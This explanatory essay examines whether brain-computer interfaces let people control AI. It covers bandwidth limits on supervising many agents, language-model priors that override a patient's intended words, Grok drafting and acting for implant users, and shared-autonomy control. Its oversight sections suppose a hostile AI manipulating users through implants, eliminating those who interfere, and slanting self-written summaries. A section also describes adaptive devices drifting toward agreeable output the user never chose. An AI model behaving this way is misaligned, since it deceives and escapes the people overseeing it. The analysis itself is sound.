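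Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why the amount a device records can grow much faster than the amount a person expresses. The brain may prepare a word that is only one of several candidates, or begin preparing a movement and then cancel it. A device with enough electrodes might detect all of these, but the person would have to recognise and confirm each one before it counted as something they had said or done, and they can confirm only at the speed of thought. A device that skipped this step would send more data but leave the person less choice. Jiang therefore expects real gains at first, from fewer errors and less effort, then diminishing returns.

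The question is still open because, as Jiang points out, these estimates all come from people using ordinary bodies, who might form plans faster than they can type or speak them. Researchers could test this with a healthy volunteer who had a very good implant. The case against Musk is already strong for information going into the brain, since the eyes deliver far more than anyone can think about.

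### Reading what 100 agents write

AI systems now often work in teams. Suppose one person supervises 100 AI agents, each writing 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Together they produce 10,000 tokens a second. An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 5.6 tokens a second, or one in every 1,800 the agents produce.

At that rate, the person would need 1,800 hours to read what the agents write in one hour. That is 225 eight-hour days, or about a working year. If an implant let the person read ten times faster with full understanding, they could read one in every 180 tokens, and each hour of the agents' work would still take about a month of full-time reading. To keep up completely, they would have to read 450,000 words, or about five novels, every minute.

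The calculation rules out only the kind of control in which a person follows everything AI agents write, for which a tenfold improvement is far too small. Nobody supervises people that way. A newspaper editor doesn't read every note her reporters take, and much of what AI agents write is working material that nobody needs to see.

A faster connection is also a one-time improvement. niplav points out that if an implant makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as fast or capable. A tenfold speed-up would be cancelled after about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) of the agents' output. That would take about three years and four months if output doubled every year, or 20 months if it doubled every six months. People who build more capable AI could buy the same implants, and niplav sees no reason to expect safety researchers to benefit more from them.

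A person with the implant would still get through ten times as much as a person without one, and a delay of a few years could be valuable if safety researchers used it well. Musk gave a similar answer when Urban objected that computers would still think much faster than people. He agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct". This is a reasonable defence of building implants, but it gives up the idea that they would let people keep pace.

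### Why a connection is not control

Even if the connection were as fast as Musk hopes, someone would still have to explain why the AI would do what the person wants. A king may talk to a brilliant minister all day and understand him perfectly, and the minister may still run the country.

To explain this, Musk told Urban that the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The comparison has some merit, because people use a great deal of intelligence to satisfy their hunger, but they also restrain it by dieting. In the same Wait But Why article, the writer Ramez Naam imagines telling a brain interface to "turn down the sugar cravings". If an AI stood in the same relation to a person as the person does to those cravings, it might decide that some of the person's wishes were unwise and turn them down too. The person would then be in Beth's position, with preferences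 partly shaped by the AI.

niplav calls the comparison "leaky" for a related reason. The worry about advanced AI is that it may be more intelligent than people and have different goals, and the limbic system is not a cleverer rival to the cortex. niplav thinks that a connection could even make matters worse. If the device could write to the brain as well as read it, a hostile AI would have a more direct way to manipulate the user. Such an AI would also have a motive to get rid of anyone able to interfere with it. niplav concludes that, for an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal, merging helps only if the AI is aligned already. In that case the alignment is what protects people, and the merger adds little.

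Even an AI with no hostile goals can be too complicated for its user to check. A 2017 reply to Musk in The Conversation describes a hypothetical airport security officer with an implant that scans thousands of faces and alerts him to possible threats. Tiny changes to a picture can cause image-recognition systems to make absurd mistakes, such as taking a person for a bicycle, and criminals could exploit this. The implant would deliver alerts instantly but would not help the officer judge whether they were right. People usually propose that the human check whether the machine's decisions are ethical, but according to the article, it is unclear how anyone could do this when the machine draws on more data than a brain can comprehend.

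### Learning values from brain data

The extra bandwidth might be useful even if people don't send more messages. The proposal to teach AI systems human values from brain recordings avoids the 10-bit limit, because nobody has to form and confirm each signal. Besides having people rate outcomes, niplav suggests having them follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and register disapproval when it takes a suspicious turn.

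An AI could learn a person's values from recordings most easily if the brain contained something it could read as those values. niplav doubts that people's ultimate goals are stored separately from their habits and their plans for reaching those goals. Jiang's distinction between what a device can decode and what a person would stand behind also matters here. A man who feels a flash of envy at a friend's success may not want an AI to act on it. Recordings would contain many such reactions, and someone would have to ask him which ones he endorses, so the process would again depend on the slow channel.

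If the method worked, it could make an AI much better at serving people, which would be valuable but isn't the same as giving them control. A good butler knows what his employer wants for breakfast without asking, but she controls him because she can send it back. People would likewise need to be able to reject what the AI does.

### A few well-chosen decisions

Another reply to the mismatch in speed is that supervisors don't need to send many bits. Choosing one plan out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one out of a million takes about 20. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, a person could supply 20 bits in two seconds. Stopping a missile launch takes one bit. Zheng and Meister apply the same reasoning to disabled users, who could direct a robot with a few spoken words.

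The hard part is knowing which bits to send. Before choosing among a million plans, a supervisor has to find out what is in them, and she will probably rely on a summary. If the AI she is supervising writes that summary, she is judging the AI by its own account. She could instead get the summary from a separate system that has no stake in the result, or read a random sample of the original work.

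Sampling works well for common problems. If 1 percent of the agents' tasks contain a certain kind of error, someone who reads 300 random tasks has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But if a disaster happens only once, a supervisor who reads a random 1 in 1,800 of the tasks has a 1 in 1,800 chance of seeing it, and reading ten times faster only raises the chance to 1 in 180. Good alarms, or a rule that the agents must stop and ask before doing anything irreversible, would help her far more than faster reading.

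This seems the best answer to the claim that people are too slow to control AI. But it weakens Musk's argument. If a few well-chosen bits are enough, people can send them with a keyboard, and the money would be better spent on alarms, summaries and independent checks than on a faster connection.

### Raising the ability to think

The reply that best fits Musk's hopes is that implants might improve thinking itself. niplav suggests that people might hold about 11 things in mind at once instead of about 7, remember more, look up facts during a conversation, or send someone a complete mental model instead of explaining it. If biological intelligence could rise far enough, humanity might not need to build superintelligent machines. niplav would like to see estimates of whether BCIs could change thinking as much as writing or the internet did.

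The gains might be very uneven. Urban and Naam distinguished knowing facts from deep understanding. In the easier cases, a person wonders about something and the answer appears in their mind, much as it now appears on a phone. The hardest case is downloading *Moby-Dick* from the cloud and immediately having opinions about its themes, as if one had read it. Naam thought that this would take a very long time, if it ever happened, and supervising AI depends mostly on this kind of understanding. Jiang is sceptical about uploading physical skills. A pattern copied from one pianist's brain would have to suit another person's hands, muscles and hearing, so the second person would still have to practise, though a device might help them learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be written directly into the brain.

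Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, built a simple mathematical model of how people might try to keep pace with AI. It compares brain-computer interfaces with brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells that might one day be added to a person's brain. In the model, the natural brain has a fixed capacity to process information, and either technology can add capacity without limit. Kitamura then assumes that the processing that makes a person's consent valid must happen in that person's brain.

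This assumption puts a ceiling on what a BCI can do. The person's capacity for genuine consent depends on the brain's own capacity and on how much information flows between the brain and the machine. The brain has to handle that flow, so the flow can't exceed Φ_H either. However powerful the machine becomes, consent under a BCI therefore stays at or below a fixed maximum:

I_BMI = g(Φ_H, I_flow) ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H),

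where g increases with both quantities. The result is close to Bostrom's objection in mathematical form.

The limit doesn't apply to an organoid, because Kitamura counts it as part of the person's brain. But an organoid puts the person's identity at risk. In the model, this risk grows with the organoid's size, as the person becomes less and less the same person. Kitamura favours combining the two technologies, because if a BCI supplies some of the extra capacity, the organoid can be smaller and the risk to identity lower. The model has three stages as AI's ability grows exponentially. At first the natural brain is enough to keep up, then any of the methods will do, and eventually only organoids or the combination will.

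The model contains no measurements, and its conclusions depend heavily on Kitamura's assumptions. The case for the combination is also weakened because only the organoid raises the ceiling on consent, so making it smaller reduces the person's capacity to consent along with the risk to their identity. If AI keeps growing exponentially, the organoid has to keep growing too for people's consent to keep pace, and the risk grows with it. Kitamura acknowledges that connecting either organoids or the combined system to a human brain is still a challenge for future research.

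## When an implant decodes speech, who chooses the words?

A few people who lost their speech to paralysis now talk through brain implants. These devices already do a modest version of what Musk proposes, since a human brain and a language model produce each sentence together. The user tries to say something, the implant records the attempt imperfectly, and the model fills the gaps with what people usually say. In some newer uses, the AI also writes whole replies or carries out tasks.

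### From electrodes to a voice

*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system whose main steps recur in later ones. The volunteer, known as T12, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. She could still make sounds, but nobody could understand her words.

Surgeons placed electrode arrays, each 3.2 millimetres square, in a region of her brain that directs speech movements. Neurons there still produced distinct patterns for different movements of the jaw, lips and tongue. Software measured the signal's power at each electrode and counted how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which suggests that a nearby neuron has fired. Engineers call these measurements neural features.

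Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converted the features into a probability for each phoneme, the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another. It might assign "p" a probability of 60 percent and "b" 30 percent, because the mouth makes the two sounds in nearly the same way.

A language model then looked for the most probable sentence, given these probabilities and the statistics of English. T12's model had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and scored each word based on the two before it. Its current best guess appeared on a screen while she was speaking, and she pressed a button to finalize the sentence. Some systems then read the text aloud. The one in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* waits for the end of the sentence and uses a synthetic copy of the user's own voice. Neuralink's software also turns phonemes into words and reads them in the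 patient's former voice, according to ForkLog's *Neuralink Patient Plays World of Warcraft Using Mind Control*.

### How the software picks a sentence

The software ranks possible sentences by a rule from probability theory:

score of a sentence ∝ how well it fits the signal × how likely it is as language

The second factor is the language-model prior, the decoder's built-in expectation of which words are likely, regardless of the brain signal.

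Suppose a nurse offers a patient a sedative, and he tries to say "I do not want it". The word "not" comes through faintly, so the signal favours his sentence over "I do want it" by only 2 to 1. The language model favours "I do want it" by 5 to 1. The scores are

- "I do not want it": 2 × 1 = 2
- "I do want it": 1 × 5 = 5

The system prints "I do want it" with 5/(5 + 2) ≈ 71 percent confidence, and the patient has accepted a drug he meant to refuse. If a clearer recording favoured the right sentence by 20 to 1, the scores would be 20 and 5, and the right sentence would win with 80 percent confidence. At 5 to 1, the signal would exactly cancel the prior, and the two sentences would tie.

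The software can print the wrong sentence without malfunctioning. If the 5-to-1 figure matches what patients say, a decoder that always prints the likelier sentence will be right in 71 percent of such cases, and one that ignored the prior would make more mistakes. But the mistakes mainly affect people who say something unexpected. If a sentence is a thousand times rarer than its nearest rival, the decoder will print it only when the signal favours it by more than a thousand to one. So a patient who refuses what most people accept, or makes an odd joke, has less control over the output than one who says the usual thing.

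Willett and colleagues' results give an idea of how much the language model contributes. Their network got 19.7 percent of T12's phonemes wrong. If the errors were independent, it would have got every sound right in only 42 percent of four-phoneme words (0.803⁴), yet about 76 percent of the words in the finished text were correct. When the researchers reran the same recordings with a better language model, word errors fell from 23.8 to 17.4 percent. They still thought the system did not rely too heavily on the language model, because the raw phonemes often made sense by themselves.

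They also found that doubling the number of electrodes cut word errors by about 43%. This supports Angle's case for high-capacity implants, since a clearer signal makes the decoder more likely to output the user's intended words when the prior favors others.

### Progress since 2021

The first decoder to work for someone with speech paralysis appeared in 2021 with a 50-word vocabulary, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*. In August 2023, T12's implant reached 62 words a minute with a much larger vocabulary. A second team's implant, announced the same month, let a woman paralysed by a stroke speak through an avatar. Both systems got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. At T12's error rate, and again assuming independent errors, about one in 15 ten-word sentences would have no errors (0.762¹⁰ ≈ 0.066).

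Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, received a more accurate system. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) reported that it got 97.5 percent of words right with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and that he had used it for more than 248 hours of conversation. By June 2026 he had used it for more than 3,800 hours, at 56 words a minute, and was working full time, according to Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*.

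His word accuracy in controlled tests was by then above 99 percent. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* reported that he rated 92 percent of his sentences in daily life as accurate or mostly correct. The two figures are compatible, because at 99 percent accuracy per word, only about 90 percent of ten-word sentences would be perfect. If the 92 percent held for all 183,000 sentences he produced, nearly 15,000 were not even mostly correct.

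Neuralink published the first figures from its speech trial, VOICE, on 28 October 2026. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8 percent word errors and a 125,000-word vocabulary, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). That is faster than Harrell but less than half the speed of ordinary conversation, with about four wrong words a minute. The trial will have about six participants. Neuralink did not disclose what task produced the figures. The task matters because people don't choose their words when they copy sentences from a screen, and in free conversation they may say things to which the language model assigns a low probability.

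Word error rates also treat all words alike. Dropping "not" from "I do not want it" counts as one error in five words, the same as dropping "it".

### Inner speech and a mental password

T12 and Harrell had to try to speak, which is tiring for people with ALS. A device that decoded imagined speech would spare them the effort, but it might also pick up thoughts they meant to keep private. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* offered some reassurance, judging it likely that imagined speech largely bypasses the regions that control speech movements, where the electrodes usually sit.

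In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) found that inner speech appeared in the motor cortex of four volunteers as a weaker version of attempted speech. When three of them imagined whole sentences, a real-time decoder got 14 to 33 percent of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. For the two who also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, it got 26 to 54 percent wrong. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also detected inner speech better than chance.

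To test whether the implant could pick up private thoughts, the researchers asked two volunteers to count shapes of a certain colour in a grid, without telling them to use words. An ordinary language model might have produced "three, four, five" just because those words often go together. So the researchers used one that allowed only numbers and predicted each without considering the numbers around it. The decoded numbers still rose as the volunteers counted, so the rise had to come from the brain signals.

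Open-ended thoughts were much harder to decode. When volunteers thought about a favourite film quotation, for example, the decoder produced more words than when they cleared their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the phrases because they could not tell whether these reflected what the volunteers had thought. Their caution was sensible, because a language model can make a fluent sentence out of a weak signal, and a reader might then credit the person with a thought they never had.

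The study tested two safeguards, and both worked with high accuracy. Brain activity differs between trying to speak and merely imagining it, so the researchers could train a decoder for attempted speech to ignore inner speech. For people who prefer to use inner speech, they built a lock that opens when the user imagines a keyword. This lets the user control when the device decodes inner speech. While the device is unlocked, though, it can still decode a stray thought, and the language model still has the same influence over the words.

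### Correcting words

When the software only corrects words, the user chooses what to say and can usually see the system's output. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* explains that Harrell could rate each sentence for accuracy and correct it with a cursor. In a Neuralink video from September 2026, a man with ALS told his partner "I love you". He started the system, thought the phrase and confirmed it, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026), which named him as Kenneth Shock. Quintet's *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (2026) instead identified him as Terry, the third participant in the trial.

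These users are unusually well placed to judge the machine's output. The patient who sees "I do want it" on the screen needs no expertise to tell that it is wrong, because he knows what he meant. Rejecting the machine's wording is harder for him. At 56 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes about 11 seconds, so if fixing a word takes another ten seconds, he nearly doubles the time he needs to say it. Meanwhile the conversation moves on, and he may let a "nearly right" sentence stand.

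Neuralink has tried to make corrections easier. When its phone keyboard gets a word wrong, it offers a few likely replacements, and the user picks one by thought, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026). This should help with ordinary words, but a rare name may not be on the list if the list comes from the same predictions that caused the mistake.

A different design leaves less room for the software to revise what the user says. Scientific American described an implant that produces a man's voice within 10 milliseconds of the brain activity behind it. He can stress a word, ask a question with the right intonation and hum a tune in three pitches. At that speed, the software can't use the end of a sentence to revise its beginning. The man also hears himself straight away and can adjust, as other speakers do. But he gives up the chance to check a sentence before anyone hears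 it.

### Drafting replies

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, uses a Neuralink implant to move a cursor. Typing this way is slow, so he had Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, write full answers from his notes. Smith chose the points and could read, change or discard each draft before anyone else saw it.

The share that came from Smith was still much smaller than if he had typed everything himself. Suppose he typed ten words and Grok returned a hundred. At about one bit per character, his notes carried roughly 50 bits of information and the reply 500, so about nine-tenths of what distinguished this reply from other possible replies came from Grok. If a chatbot offered him four finished replies and he picked one, his choice would carry at most two bits. Much of the added wording may not matter to him, and politicians keep control of their policies even when others write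 their speeches. But wording also conveys humour, warmth and degrees of confidence, which are much of what people mean by someone's voice.

Smith would easily notice a draft that contradicted his notes, but it would be harder to notice one that was a little more cheerful or certain than he was, especially if he read hundreds of them and came to think of the style as his own. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* relayed MIT Technology Review's concern that the arrangement blurs the line between what he intends to say and what Grok suggests. It pointed to a post in which he described typing "straight from my brain" and used several em-dashes, which chatbots often use. The dashes are weak evidence, since plenty of people use them too, but the post does show how little a reader can tell from the text alone about who chose the words. The neurologist Eran Klein described the choice as a trade-off between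 speed and accuracy.

### Acting on a command

In a video Neuralink released on 29 October 2026, Shock imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and the decoder passed his request to an AI agent based on Grok. The agent took over his computer screen and opened YouTube. Neuralink considers this an early prototype, one of several its engineers developed during 72 hours at Shock's home.

Shock might need dozens of small cursor movements to complete a task, and he would have to watch every one. An agent needs only one sentence from him. He chose the goal but not the steps, although he could see them on the screen. To stop the agent, he would probably need to send another command, and an agent can click on several things before he finishes forming it. That hardly matters when the task is opening YouTube. If the agent were sending money or deleting files, he would need a rule that it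 must ask first, as would anyone using an agent without an implant.

An implant adds the risk that the agent receives the wrong command. At the 5.8 percent error rate that Neuralink reported, an eight-word request would contain at least one wrong word about 38 percent of the time (1 − 0.942⁸). A person who sees an error in a text can fix it, but an agent may act on the error before anyone can correct it. The agent may also guess what a garbled request meant, adding its own expectations to the decoder's. The guess will sometimes be right, but at other times it will turn harmless nonsense into a sensible request that Shock never made.

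Shock used to start and stop the decoder with a button, a real burden for someone with severe paralysis. The same engineers replaced the button with software that detects from his brain activity when he is trying to speak and switches itself on and off (Antipov, 2026, *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего*). This gave Shock a more natural way to talk, but pressing the button had also been clear evidence that he meant to say something. When he uses the agent, saying "Hey Neuralink" in his head partly replaces the button. For ordinary speech, he now depends on the detector to distinguish an attempt to speak from a passing thought.

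### When help drifts from the user's goals

Each of these systems could improve by learning from its user, but *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) describes how that could go wrong. Suppose a speech implant learns which suggestions its user accepts quickly. He is tired, so he quickly accepts short, agreeable sentences that are good enough. The implant then offers more of them, and he speaks faster and makes fewer corrections. After a year he sounds fluent but rarely says anything complicated or disagreeable, although he still has such things to say.

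Nagarajan calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting". It occurs when the device adapts its help over repeated use in a way that improves a short-term measure and damages something the user cares about in the long run. In symbols, as the assistance a changes,

ΔP_proximal(a) > 0 while ΔG_durable(a) < 0,

where P is the short-term measure, such as speed or quick acceptance, and G is a lasting goal that researchers must specify in advance, such as saying what one means. A device that is too pushy from the start and never changes has a different fault, which she calls over-assistance. She also distinguishes her concept from automation bias, because the main fault lies in how the device adapts. The user may be checking every sentence as carefully as before.

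Her remedy is a gate that decides how much help to give at each moment. It takes account of the strength of the brain signal, the uncertainty, the stakes, the user's fatigue and the user's goals, and then selects one of three modes:

- Fast: when the signal is clear and little is at stake, the device acts, for example by completing a word.
- Guarded: when it is moderately uncertain, it shows its confidence, offers alternatives or asks for a quick confirmation.
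- Slow: when uncertainty or the stakes are high, it asks explicitly, holds back or returns control to the user.

Nagarajan leaves the exact rule open. A simple version would weigh the delay from asking against the expected harm from a mistake. If a confirmation takes three seconds and the decoder's confidence is 99 percent, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would be worse for the user than losing five minutes (3 seconds ÷ 0.01). The device could then order tea without asking but would check before accepting a sedative. At 71 percent confidence, the threshold falls to about ten seconds, so the device should nearly always ask the patient in the earlier example.

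The weak point is that software has to estimate the stakes. A gate that misclassifies a medical refusal as small talk would let the wrong sentence through without giving the user a say. Asking too often is also a problem, since a tired person may start confirming everything. A user could reduce the first problem by setting fixed rules, such as requiring the software to always ask before speaking to a doctor or spending money.

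Nagarajan's paper sets out a framework and reports no trial of it, but she proposes a good way to test the effect of the device's help. Researchers would feed the same decoded brain signals into several versions of a device: one with no help, one that completes sentences and one that completes them only when its confidence is high. Any difference in the results would come from the help. Besides speed, the researchers would measure how often users corrected the meaning, whether they recognised the words as their own and how well they managed when the help was reduced. The last measure is especially useful because a user's feeling of authorship needs some independent support. Bashford and Mehring's volunteers felt in control of a hand that moved at random.

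### What users had before

Users compare an implant with their alternatives, such as choosing letters with their eyes or having a relative speak for them. Like a decoder, a relative who finishes someone's sentences is guessing from expectations, but the user can turn off a decoder more easily than stop a relative. Compared with these alternatives, even a decoder that makes mistakes gives users back control that illness had taken.

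Shock ordered a coffee through his phone without anyone relaying his words. He also phoned his wife, whom he had first got to know over the phone, and they were soon teasing each other as they used to. The first user of a rival implant from Paradromics answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren during a live call in September 2026. Harrell returned to full-time work. The companies chose which moments to publicise, so these stories don't show how a typical user feels, but the gains are real.

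Users may also prefer a less accurate method. All the volunteers who tried both methods in Kunz and colleagues' real-time tests preferred inner speech because it took less effort and looked less conspicuous, even though attempted speech generally gave better results. Nagarajan thinks fast assistance is essential for practical devices and that some people may reasonably choose speed over fine control. Users should be free to make that choice, provided they can change it later.

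This argument is strong for people who cannot speak, but it does not apply to the healthy people whom Musk and Altman want to merge with AI. People with a working voice already choose every word without a language model's influence. An implant that decoded their speech would restore no lost control, and it would add the model's predictions to sentences they could have spoken themselves.

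## Does a noninvasive interface leave more control with the user?

Users can take off a noninvasive interface at any time, which seems to leave them more control. But its signal is much poorer than an implant's, and engineers usually compensate with software that guesses what the user wants. As a result, the machine can supply more of each movement than it would with an implant.

### Why the machine has to help

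An EEG electrode records only the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons that are active at the same time. The skull blurs this signal, so neighbouring electrodes record much the same thing. Blinks, eye movements and tense jaw muscles often produce stronger signals at the scalp than the brain does.

An experiment in *Feel Your Reach* shows how little EEG can reveal about a person's hand movements. Participants used a robotic arm to follow a moving object on a screen while software reconstructed their hand movements from the EEG signal. The reconstructed paths correlated with the real ones at only 0.24 to 0.29, so they captured less than a tenth of the variation (0.29² ≈ 0.08).

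A signal this weak can still indicate which of a few options the user prefers. Designers add information from other sources, such as a camera that finds the objects on a table or a list of the buttons on a screen. If a person sends "forward" to a robotic arm that is facing a cup, the software can treat the command as a request for a drink and plan the reach and grip itself. As with the language-model prior in a speech implant, this reduces mistakes overall but gives less control to a user who wants something unusual.

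### Combining two commands

Shared control is an arrangement in which a person's command and a machine's own command are combined into one action. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual rule, which is a weighted average:

action = (1 − α) × the person's command + α × the machine's command

The number α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Suppose that α is 0.7, the person steers straight ahead (0°), and the machine steers at 60° at the same speed. The two parts of the movement are

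- forward: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × cos 60° = 0.65
- sideways: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × sin 60° ≈ 0.61

They move together at about 43°, since arctan(0.61/0.65) ≈ 43°. That is 17° off the machine's original course and 43° off the person's.

Under this rule, a person can also lose the power to refuse. If they steer directly against the machine, the result is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so they still travel in the machine's direction at 40 percent of full speed. At equal speeds, once α is above 0.5, a person can't stop the machine by steering against it and needs a separate way to stop it.

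Many systems raise α, the software's share of control, as the software becomes more confident that it has identified the user's goal. This works well if the software is more accurate when it is more confident. But when it is confident and wrong, the user has the least power to correct it.

### The UCLA copilot

The best-known recent test of this approach comes from Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave EEG users an AI "copilot" to help them control a computer cursor and a robotic arm. The journal version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, followed in 2025. Three of the four participants had no impairment, and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down.

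The decoder only had to distinguish four actions. The paralysed man tried to move his left leg, his right leg or both legs, or kept still, to signal left, right, up or down. The others actually moved their hands and feet.

People look where they want a cursor to go, so a decoder might learn to follow signals from the eyes instead of the brain. To rule this out, the researchers had the words "left leg" appear at any of eight places on the screen during training, so that the direction of gaze gave no clue. They later tested whether the target's position could be predicted from the decoder's internal signals. The predictions were right 8 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

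In the cursor task, participants had up to 24 seconds to reach one of eight small targets and stay on it for half a second. The copilot had a map of the possible targets but no information about which was correct. It estimated the user's goal from the cursor's path and pulled the cursor towards the likely targets, much as electric charges attract. The cursor's velocity was

0.6 × the decoded velocity + 0.3 × the copilot's velocity.

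With the copilot, the paralysed man hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. The preprint had put the figure at 4.3 times for him and 2.3 times for the other participants. In the preprint, the copilot made no significant difference to how soon the cursor first touched the target, but the median time users then spent settling on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds. The copilot seems to have helped mainly by stopping the cursor once the user had brought it to the right place.

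In the arm task, the user steered a robotic arm above a table with four coloured blocks and four coloured crosses, all located by a camera. With the copilot, the arm automatically grasped a block when it came within 2.54 centimetres of it, and put the block down when it came that close to a cross. Without the copilot, the user had to keep the arm within a small area for four seconds to trigger each grasp or release.

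The paralysed man made 32 attempts alone and 32 with the copilot to move a single block to a named cross. He never succeeded alone, but succeeded 10 times with the copilot. The other three participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts alone and 63 of 80 with the copilot.

He then moved four blocks to four crosses in a set order, which took a median of about six and a half minutes. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reported that he could not complete this task without AI. The published trial counts include unaided attempts only for single blocks, so that claim seems to be based on his 32 failures with single blocks.

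In the longer task, 93 percent of his blocks ended up on the right cross, compared with 10 out of 32 in the single-block trials, largely because he could correct mistakes. The copilot would pick up any block the arm passed over, including the wrong one. In a single-block trial this counted as a failure, but in the longer task he could put the block back and try again.

### His share and the machine's

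The man determined which block the arm reached and where it took the block. The machine found the objects, lowered the arm, closed the gripper and let go. But the researchers had chosen the block and the cross so that they could score the result. The experiment tested whether he could get a choice carried out, and at home he would make the choice himself.

His 10 successes in 32 attempts are good evidence that his brain signals made a difference. If the arm had wandered at random and the copilot had completed every pick-up and release, it would have taken the right block a quarter of the time and then found the right cross a quarter of the time, for an average of 2 successes in 32. The probability of getting 10 or more by luck is about 1 in 60,000.

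The cursor results are harder to interpret. A trial ended only when the cursor settled on the correct target or time ran out, so a cursor that drifted from one target to another might have reached the correct one eventually. Three further experiments would help to separate the contributions:

- To measure the person's share, leave the copilot on but secretly replace his live brain signals with a recording from a trial in which he was aiming elsewhere. The fall in his success rate is what his own signals were adding.
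- To measure the machine's share, switch off one part of its help at a time. The study removed the camera's guidance and added the four-second wait together, so nobody can tell how many of the 32 failures came from the wait.
- To find out whether he can refuse, make the copilot aim for the wrong target in some trials and count how often he still reaches the right one.

Participants in the arm task knew whether the copilot was on. That was reasonable, because it let them adjust their strategy, but these experiments would work better if participants didn't know.

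Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer who was not involved, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that the AI helps without taking control away from the user. The block results support him on whether the user chooses the goal, but they give only indirect evidence on whether the user can refuse the AI's actions. In four of the man's seven longer trials, the copilot also considered which way the arm was heading when it chose an object. It twice failed to release a block when it should have and once picked up the wrong block. Each error delayed him by 5 to 18 seconds.

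Fernández also pointed out that the study had only one patient and did not use everyday tasks. Two more paralysed volunteers had tried the system for a day, but their attempted leg movements did not produce clear enough signals, and the researchers did not look for other movements that might have worked. Even the successful participant lost a session because severe phantom pain kept the team from training a good decoder.

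### Whether help feels like a loss of control

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured how the blending rule feels to users. Their 24 participants used a joystick to steer a robotic arm towards a can, so there was no brain signal to decode. The researchers set α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling participants the value. After each attempt, participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

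The ratings fell as α rose. People felt more in control when the arm took a longer, less efficient path (correlation 0.52). Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor this feeling through the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement, which would be 43° in the example above. These people felt less in control even though the robot had the correct goal in every trial.

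The control participants felt only partly matched the control they had. The arm moved only while they pushed the joystick, which also set the arm's speed. At α = 1, they had no control over direction but could still stop the arm by letting go.

Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), people used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. Their sense of agency rose with automation and declined only when the machine's share of control exceeded 90 percent. The results likely differ because people compare what happens with what they were trying to do. The two match when automation helps keep the cursor on target, but not when an arm visibly turns away from the joystick's direction.

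The feeling is also easy to manipulate. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked people to stop a moving circle by pressing a key. In 86 percent of the trials, the circle stopped regardless of the key. People felt more responsible for stopping it if it flashed white when they pressed, although the flash didn't affect their control. A company could add such a flash to a headset much more easily than it could reduce α.

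### Three levels of automation

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of automation, each dividing a task differently between users and robots. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs, using two robots to serve themselves food and drink in a simulated kitchen. Each pair tried all three levels and had to get the four correct items onto the table within ten minutes.

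| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user did | Steered the robot with their eyes; chose each object and action | Chose a destination, an object and an action | Chose a drink and a meal |
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time to finish | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent giving commands | 249 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

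Most pairs could not get their dinner when they did nearly everything themselves, so having more control over the steps left them with less control over the outcome. Participants generally preferred full automation because it was the least work. Their sense of positive agency tended to be higher under shared autonomy than under full automation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

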